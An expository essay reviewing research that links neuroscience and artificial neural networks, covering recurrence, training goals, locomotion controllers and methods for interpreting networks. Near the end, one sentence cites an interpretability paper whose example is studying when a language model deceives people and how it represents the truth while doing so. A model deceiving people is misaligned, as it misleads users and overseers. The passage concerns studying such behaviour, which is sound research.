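All four networks reproduce the human trend, so we can't tell from the trend which mechanism the brain uses. Recordings from a late visual area may not be enough to identify it either. De-noising appeared in the late layers of these networks even though those layers had no recurrence, whereas earlier researchers had taken de-noising in late visual areas as evidence that recurrence there causes it. As in the attention experiments, a pattern found in one layer may have begun in an earlier one.

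Measurements from early areas should be more useful, because the mechanisms make opposite predictions there. Lindsay and colleagues looked for these differences in existing brain scans of five people who had viewed blurred and clean versions of 20 images. They treated the first two seconds of each eight-second viewing as the feedforward response and the last two as the response after recurrence. No one showed significantly negative de-noising in any visual area. Two people showed significant de-noising in both hemispheres, particularly in the primary visual cortex. One of them also showed a clear drop in dimensionality, as predictive feedback would require.

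This only weakly supports predictive feedback. The scans provide little data and measure timing poorly, as Lindsay and colleagues acknowledge. In Xie and colleagues' experiment, recurrence began to change representations after about a tenth of a second, so a two-second "feedforward" window would already include most of the effects of recurrence.

### What the recurrent signal carries

A different experiment gives some support to the idea that networks keep information that seems irrelevant to the answer. In *Category-orthogonal object features guide information processing in recurrent neural networks*, Thorat, Aldegheri and Kietzmann (2021) trained five networks to identify digits and items of clothing among scrambled fragments of other objects. The objects varied in location, orientation and size, none of which reveals the category. The networks ran for four steps and got 81.2 per cent right,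 compared with 5 per cent for guessing among the 20 categories.

The recurrent signal in these networks multiplied feedforward activity by 1 + s, where s is the sum of the lateral and feedback inputs. Lindsay and Miller's attention model uses a factor of the same form, 1 + βf, but these networks learned theirs in training. Thorat and colleagues found that simple readouts could recover an object's location, orientation and size from the networks' activity, with average accuracy rising from 65.2 per cent at the first step to 84.9 per cent at the fourth. Each property had two possible values, so chance was 50 per cent.

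To find out whether the network used this information, Thorat and colleagues swapped the recurrent signals. While a network was processing one image, they replaced the recurrent signal to one layer with the signal from a version of the image in which the object was somewhere else. As a control, they changed the signal by the same amount in a random direction. Any large change to a network's activity might impair it, so they measured the importance of location as the extra loss from the misleading signal:

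(accuracy with the control change − accuracy with the swapped signal) / original accuracy.

Misleading signals about location did more harm than the control when they reached the input at the third and fourth steps, which was also when feedback visibly removed most of the clutter. In the convolutional layers, orientation, size and category mattered too. So these networks located the object and used its position to suppress everything else.

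In *Recurrent connections facilitate occluded object recognition by explaining-away*, Kang, Midler and colleagues (2026) describe a related process for partly hidden objects. In explaining-away, a network that has recognised the object in front can attribute the missing parts of the object behind to the overlap, instead of treating them as features of an unfamiliar object. Kang and colleagues compared 23 network designs on pictures in which one item of clothing covered 50 to 75 per cent of another. The recurrent networks explained away the missing parts but the feedforward ones did not, and an experiment on people gave results consistent with explaining-away. However, most of the recurrent networks had to name the front object first, and Kang and colleagues attribute the effect to this order as well as to the recurrent connections.

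Recurrence was not necessary for high accuracy. A feedforward network with twelve convolutional layers was nearly as accurate as the best recurrent network, though it apparently used a different method. Accuracy depended mainly on the number of processing steps, counting both layers and repetitions.

### Do recurrent networks make human mistakes?

The evidence so far suggests that recurrence does not make a network's mistakes on difficult pictures more human-like, although it might be expected to if the brain relies on recurrence for such pictures. In *Recurrent issues with deep neural networks of visual recognition*, Maniquet, Op de Beeck and Costantino (2024) tested 13 networks and human volunteers on objects from eight categories, shown with clutter, occlusion and other disruptions. They compared confusion matrices, which record how often each category is mistaken for each of the others.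 Within two families of networks, adding recurrence made the confusions less like those of people. Large feedforward networks matched people best.

Many of the recurrent networks were larger than the feedforward versions they extended, so size could have distorted the comparison. A fuller study, *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition* (Maniquet, Op de Beeck and Costantino, 2025), added two deeper feedforward networks to control for size and analysed data from 218 people. Masking reduced people's accuracy on the harder pictures but not significantly on the easier ones, so the task produced the effect that recurrence is meant to explain. Size predicted the networks' accuracy, and recurrence made no significant difference once size was taken into account. Larger recurrent networks matched human confusions less well than smaller ones, while feedforward networks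 showed no such decline.

These results are evidence against the idea that adding recurrence automatically makes a model more human. They are weaker evidence about recurrence in the brain, because Maniquet and colleagues trained the networks only on ordinary photographs and on objects against plain backgrounds, so the recurrent connections were not trained to deal with the disruptions used in the test. Lindsay's task-trained connections were trained to do this, but she and her co-authors did not compare the networks' mistakes with people's.

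### The same images, different goals

Training also matters in networks without recurrence. In *Divergent representations of ethological visual inputs*, Lindsay, Merel and colleagues (2021) examined how the goal of training shapes what a network represents. This work also came from London, in collaboration with a researcher at the AI company DeepMind.

Lindsay and her colleagues trained networks with the same convolutional design on images from the viewpoint of a simulated rat. The rat had four tasks: climbing out of a valley, jumping over gaps, touching a ball twice at the right interval, and searching a maze. The reinforcement learning network was part of a larger system that controlled the rat's body and learned from rewards. The other networks learned from images that the trained rat had collected. The supervised networks were also given the correct answers, while the unsupervised ones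 learned from the images alone.

The table lists the eight training goals and the number of dimensions needed to capture 85 per cent of the variation in each network's last layer.

| Type of training | Goal | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | Predict the reward following an image | 1.3 |
| Supervised | Identify which of the four tasks the rat is doing | 4.3 |
| Supervised | Report the rat's orientation | 3.7 |
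| Supervised | Do all three | 7 |
| Unsupervised | Decide whether two images are consecutive | 5.3 |
| Unsupervised | Reconstruct the image (standard autoencoder) | 10.7 |
| Unsupervised | Reconstruct the image (variational autoencoder) | 8 |
| Reinforcement | Control the body to earn rewards | 22 |

Lindsay and colleagues compared the networks by measuring how differently each one responded to every pair of test images, then checking whether the same pairs were similar or different in other networks. This method, representational similarity analysis, works even when the units of two networks do not correspond. The early layers were fairly similar whatever the training goal, but the later layers diverged. The reinforcement learning network differed most from the rest. Its units were more selective, each responding to fewer images, and its patterns of activity for most pairs of images were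 almost unrelated.

The high dimensionality might simply reflect the complexity of the rat's body, which takes 38 control signals. To test this, Lindsay and colleagues trained new networks to predict the rat's next action. Images alone were almost useless. Networks that also received the body's position and movement predicted actions moderately well but ignored the images. Yet the rat needed vision to do its tasks. Lindsay and colleagues conclude that the visual network probably helps the rat identify goals and plan over longer periods, rather than choose each movement. A researcher who studied the visual network by itself could easily miss this. Untrained networks also had high dimensionality in their last layers, so reinforcement learning may preserve it where other training goals remove it.

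Lindsay and colleagues then compared the networks with recordings from five visual areas in mice that had viewed natural scenes. One layer of the reinforcement learning network gave the best average match to all five areas. This is suggestive, since most earlier work had compared brains with supervised or unsupervised networks, but it is not strong evidence that rewards shape the mouse's visual system. The study had only one reinforcement learning network, against three for each other goal, and some individual networks trained to recognise consecutive images matched an area better. A good model should also match early areas with its early layers and late areas with its late ones, but here the same layer gave the best average match to all five. Bowers and colleagues also criticise this kind of comparison.

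### How much can the wiring do before training?

Even the untrained networks in the 2021 study represented images much as many of the trained ones did, particularly in the early layers. A network's structure can therefore shape how it processes information before any learning takes place. Lindsay has explored this at NYU with Nikhil Bhattasali and others in controllers for walking, a skill that some animals have within hours of birth.

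*Neural Circuit Architectural Priors for Quadruped Locomotion* (Bhattasali, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2024) describes a controller for a four-legged robot based on circuits in the mammalian spinal cord. Each leg has one unit for bending and one for extending, and the two inhibit each other, so the leg swings back and forth. Connections between the legs make them move together or in alternation. The team set these connections by hand and trained only the parts that process sensory signals and convert the rhythm into joint movements. The controller had 92 parameters, compared with 79,372 in a standard network, and performed about as well in simulation. A physical robot walked in most trials with this controller but fell immediately with the standard network. Shrinking the standard network made it worse, so having fewer parameters does not explain the controller's success.

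The robot study was mainly about engineering. In *Neural Circuit Architectural Priors for Rat Locomotion*, Bhattasali, Cui and colleagues (2026) brought the approach closer to biology with an improved version of the simulated rat's body. They rewarded the controller for standing and for moving at a target speed, without giving it recordings of real rats to imitate. It learned to switch from walking to trotting to bounding as speed increased. As in real rats, each foot spent less time on the ground at higher speeds but about the same time in the air. However, the steps were too long at intermediate speeds, and the knees and elbows bent too little.

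Because the controller's units correspond to known types of spinal neuron, Bhattasali and colleagues could compare ablation in the model with ablation in animals. Bounding is the only coordinated gait in mice that lack two of these types, V0v and V0d. Silencing both types in the model likewise replaced trotting with bounding. Gradually reducing their activity in the model gave a new prediction that trotting should persist until activity falls to about 35 per cent of normal, then give way to bounding by about 10 per cent.

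The match with mice is not fully independent, because Bhattasali and colleagues took the connections between the legs from an earlier model of the spinal cord, tuned them by hand and left them fixed during training. The ablation therefore shows that the circuit keeps its known behaviour when it has to move a realistic body, not that training discovered the mechanism. The prediction about partial silencing is a better test, because experimenters could check it in mice by weakening these neurons without removing them.

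## Can the tools of neuroscience explain a neural network?

Neuroscientists who record from hundreds of neurons at once need statistical tools to make sense of the data. Some tools measure which stimuli each neuron responds to most, some reduce the activity of a population to a few patterns, and some compare the representations in two brain areas. Researchers usually check that these tools are mathematically sound, but in her 2022 paper on testing them, Lindsay argues that researchers rarely check whether the tools lead to true explanations of how a circuit works. Almost any analysis of a complicated system will produce some story, and a satisfying story can still be false. She cites the philosopher Carl Craver's warning that the pleasure of understanding is "often indistinguishable from the pleasure of misunderstanding". Failed analyses also tend to go unpublished, which makes the tools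 look more reliable than they are.

Other researchers share the concern. Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, estimates that one form of the problem, circular reasoning that presents existing knowledge as new discovery, has affected more than 3,000 studies. Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, ask whether a network's success at reproducing neural recordings is evidence for its architecture over others.

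Lindsay proposes testing the tools on trained artificial networks, because experimenters have more complete access to them than to even the simplest animals, such as the worm *C. elegans*. Researchers who can't explain a result in an animal often suggest that it was caused by input from an area they didn't record, but they can record every part of an artificial network. Lindsay and David Bau made the case again in *Testing Methods of Neural Systems Understanding* (2023), which argues that such tests would teach researchers about networks and brains, but most of all about the tools.

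### From a result to an intervention

Lindsay's standard for a tool is experimentally validated understanding. The tool's result must suggest an intervention, and the intervention must have the predicted effect. She distinguishes four grades of outcome:

1. Null: the analysis finds nothing, or nobody can interpret what it finds.
2. Interpretable but not actionable: the result gives researchers some intuition about the network but is too vague to guide an experiment.
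3. Actionable: the result suggests a specific experiment.
4. Confirmed: researchers do the experiment, and it comes out as predicted.

Her worked example is a network that classifies handwritten digits despite several types of noise in the images. The tool is demixed principal component analysis, which tries to separate the effects that different features of a task have on neural activity. For a digit *d* with noise of type *n*, a unit's average response is

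response(d, n) = overall average + effect of d + effect of n + interaction.

Suppose a unit's average response is 5, and its response is 2 higher than average for images of the digit 3 and 1 lower for speckled images. If the two effects simply added up, its response to a speckled 3 would be 6. If the response is 7 instead, the extra 1 is the interaction. The tool analyzes all the units in a layer together to find a small number of components, or patterns of activity across the layer, that account for as much of the variation as possible. Ideally, each component reflects only one of these effects.

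If every component still mixes digit and noise, the result is null. If the components separate cleanly, the layer seems to keep information about the digit apart from information about the noise. The noise components should then be useless for recognising digits. To test this, the experimenter rebuilds the layer's activity without them, passes it on to the rest of the network and measures accuracy. If accuracy rises, the tool has passed the test on this network.

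Predicting a rise makes the test demanding, since most damage to a network lowers its accuracy. A failure would be harder to interpret. The task-trained recurrent networks in Lindsay's London experiments may have used information about how an image was degraded to work out which digit it showed. Removing the noise components from such a network would reduce its accuracy even if the tool had identified them correctly, because the network would need them, contrary to the test's assumption.

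Lindsay wants researchers to test many tools on many networks, choose the combinations in advance and report every outcome. A table in her paper scores three tools on four networks, but its entries only illustrate the format. She ran none of the tests for the paper. In the summary of an undated seminar, listed under NYU, she calls the project a "proposed research plan" and invites feedback.

Some studies with other aims also serve as tests of a single tool. In the Othello study, the nonlinear readout would earn the top grade, because altering the model's activity changed its moves as the readout predicted. Tuning would get a mixed grade from Lindsay and Miller's attention experiments, where boosting the units tuned to a category improved detection at late layers but did little at early ones. Lindsay also cites a study of recurrent networks that found a weakness in representational similarity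 analysis, the method she used to compare the simulated rat's networks. The method's results depended partly on features of the networks unrelated to their function.

### The same tools on a microprocessor

Jonas and Kording (2017) had already applied many of neuroscience's standard tools to a system that engineers understand completely. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, they simulated all 3,510 transistors of the processor used in the Apple I and Atari's early games console, and treated three video games as its behaviours.

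Jonas and Kording first removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each game would still start. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. The remaining 385 were necessary for some games but not others. Each of these does a small job that a game happens to need, such as part of an addition, though a neuroscientist might conclude that the chip contains "Donkey Kong transistors". The activity of some transistors also depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel displayed, though the five shown as examples had no direct role in setting it.

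Another tool, Granger causality, tests for influence by checking whether one region's past activity helps predict another's. It found some of the chip's real connections and missed others. Dimensionality reduction produced components that followed the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory. Knowing that these signals exist doesn't explain how the chip runs a program. Jonas and Kording concede that they recorded only the start of each game, and that simpler tasks, each requiring a single operation, might have made the removals more informative.

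They could judge the tools because they knew the right answer. Lindsay sees a risk in this, because someone who knows the answer may steer the analysis towards it. Systems with known answers also tend to have the tidy mechanisms that researchers already expect. She considers it an advantage for testing tools that network models are black boxes, though critics complain that these models just replace one black box with another. A tool that reveals a mechanism nobody had thought of passes a harder test than one that recovers a known mechanism, and the intervention shows whether the mechanism is real.

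However, a successful intervention can't fully replace a known answer. Removing a Donkey Kong transistor stops Donkey Kong every time, as predicted, yet the explanation that the transistor is specific to that game is wrong. To expose the error, an experimenter has to test a prediction that goes beyond the original finding, for example that the transistor won't matter for any new game. The strictness of Lindsay's standard therefore depends on which interventions researchers choose.

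### Would a tool that works on a network work on a brain?

Lindsay thinks artificial networks are a better test of neuroscience's tools than a microprocessor because they share more basic properties with the brain. Large differences remain, but she argues that a test is fair if the network meets the tool's own requirements. Researchers can use the same tool on two species without assuming that their brains work alike, and the results may show that they work differently.

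Some tools do not meet this condition. Most artificial networks always respond to the same input in the same way, so they are poorly suited to testing methods that measure brain rhythms or shared noise between neurons. Researchers could add the noise, but the results would depend heavily on how they added it. This rules out the methods needed to study Lindsay and Miller's own suggestion that attention works partly by changing correlations between neurons. Other missing features, such as separate excitatory and inhibitory cells, are easier to add.

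A tool may also rely on unstated assumptions. It might work on brains only because evolution shaped them, or because their connections learn from local information. Lindsay's answer is to train networks with more biological learning rules and check whether the tools work better or worse on them.

Her argument is more convincing for tools that fail. If a tool can't explain a network in which researchers can record everything, its users need a reason to expect it to do better in a brain. A success is less informative, because the brain is noisy and experimenters record only a small sample of its neurons. In her abstract for a talk, printed in The Brains Blog's *Grace Lindsay to livestream "Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience"* (2022), Lindsay wrote that successful tools "can be considered vetted" for use on real neural data. That goes too far unless the tools also succeed when experimenters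 add noise to the network and hide most of its units.

### Is there a short explanation to find?

If every tool failed to explain a network, the tools might be bad, or the network might have no explanation short enough for a person to follow. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, take the second possibility seriously. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but after training its knowledge lies in millions of weights. They compare tic-tac-toe with Go. Three rules can make a player unbeatable at tic-tac-toe, although there are 255,168 possible games. Nobody has found a short set of rules for playing Go well, and a player who knows a few good rules still has much to learn.

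Lillicrap and Kording expect object recognition to be more like Go, because much of what people know about objects is particular facts, such as that clowns often hold balloons. Attempts to compress networks support this view. Researchers could not readily shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, or translate even the small networks that read handwritten digits into a form people could follow. Lillicrap and Kording therefore recommend that neuroscientists explain the architecture, objectives and learning rules that produce a trained brain. They acknowledge that the brain may be easier to understand than an artificial network, for example if it is more modular.

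Lindsay replies that a network, like the brain, must have some description shorter than a full list of its weights and activity values. This reply is weak, because a description made of 100,000 numbers is shorter than one made of millions but still no use to a human reader. Her better reply is that if extensive testing showed that simple explanations mostly can't be found, neuroscientists would need to know, since many of them are looking for such explanations in the brain.

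The two sides also disagree less than they seem to, because they expect different things from an explanation. Lillicrap and Kording mean a description complete enough that someone could program a working network from it. Lindsay wants a simplified account that lets researchers make predictions. One example she gives is that the visual system gradually untangles its representations of different objects until they are easy to tell apart. Nobody could build a visual system from that idea, but researchers can use it to predict how representations should change from one area to the next. Lillicrap and Kording accept that partial descriptions of this kind may be useful.

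Lindsay herself co-wrote a 2019 paper with Richards and others that takes a similar position. It argued for explaining brain function through architecture and learning algorithms instead of fine biological detail, according to The Transmitter's *Can an emerging field called 'neural systems understanding' explain the brain?* In 2022, Lindsay cited the paper when describing the view that neuroscientists should largely give up on compact accounts of trained systems.

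The two positions are compatible if they answer different questions. Goals and learning rules can explain why a network developed the representations it has, which was the subject of Lindsay's simulated rat study. On their own, they can't explain why someone misses a faint shape and then sees it after a hint, because the person's brain has the same architecture and learning rules both times. To explain that, researchers need to know what the trained system does differently the second time.

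Newer work gives some reason for optimism about understanding trained networks. Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, revisits InceptionV1, an older image network in which almost no neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. With an improved architecture, but the same size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent of them are. Cammarata's argument is a working hypothesis, and the attention experiments showed that a neuron's preference can be a poor guide to its role. But the result suggests that some of the difficulty in interpreting neurons came from the design of particular networks and is not an inevitable result of training.

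### A joint field

At an NYU workshop in March 2023, Lindsay proposed that researchers who study brains and those who study artificial networks should form a single field, "neural systems understanding". The AI researchers there already talked about ablation and probing, much as neuroscientists do. The Transmitter reports that she expected neuroscience to benefit most, because after more than a century it still lacks a general theory of the brain. She had thought that people who build artificial networks would come to neuroscientists for help, but in her opinion her field was "not delivering".

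Research by Katharina Dobs, a psychologist at Justus Liebig University Giessen, is an example of what neuroscience could gain. She and her colleagues trained a network to recognise 450 types of object and the faces of 1,700 celebrities, then silenced parts of it. Silencing some units impaired recognition of either faces or objects but not both, while damage to an early layer impaired both equally. They also trained the network to classify food, expecting no specialised units because nobody had found a specialised food area in the human visual system. The network developed them anyway, and other teams have since found areas specialised for food in people. Ablation was more useful here than on the microprocessor, probably because recognising faces and recognising food are more distinct skills than starting two video games. The later finding in people is the kind of lead that Lindsay hopes a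 joint field would produce, though it doesn't prove that the brain specialises for the same reason as the network.

*Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), with Zhonghao He as first author and Anna Ivanova and Lindsay as senior authors, organises the methods of such a field by David Marr's three levels. Besides the algorithmic level, where Lindsay places her own explanations, there is a computational level, which concerns the problem a system solves, and an implementation level, which concerns the parts that carry out the algorithm. To study deception, one of the paper's examples, a researcher might ask when a language model deceives people, how it represents the truth while doing so, and which units hold that representation. The distinction also helps to explain the results on the microprocessor, where Jonas and Kording wanted to recover the algorithm but removing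 transistors gave them facts about implementation.

Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved away from trying to understand every mechanism in a network. Jack Lindsey (2026), not to be confused with Grace Lindsay, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now favours work likely to help AI safety within 6 to 18 months, and research that describes models at different levels of abstraction.
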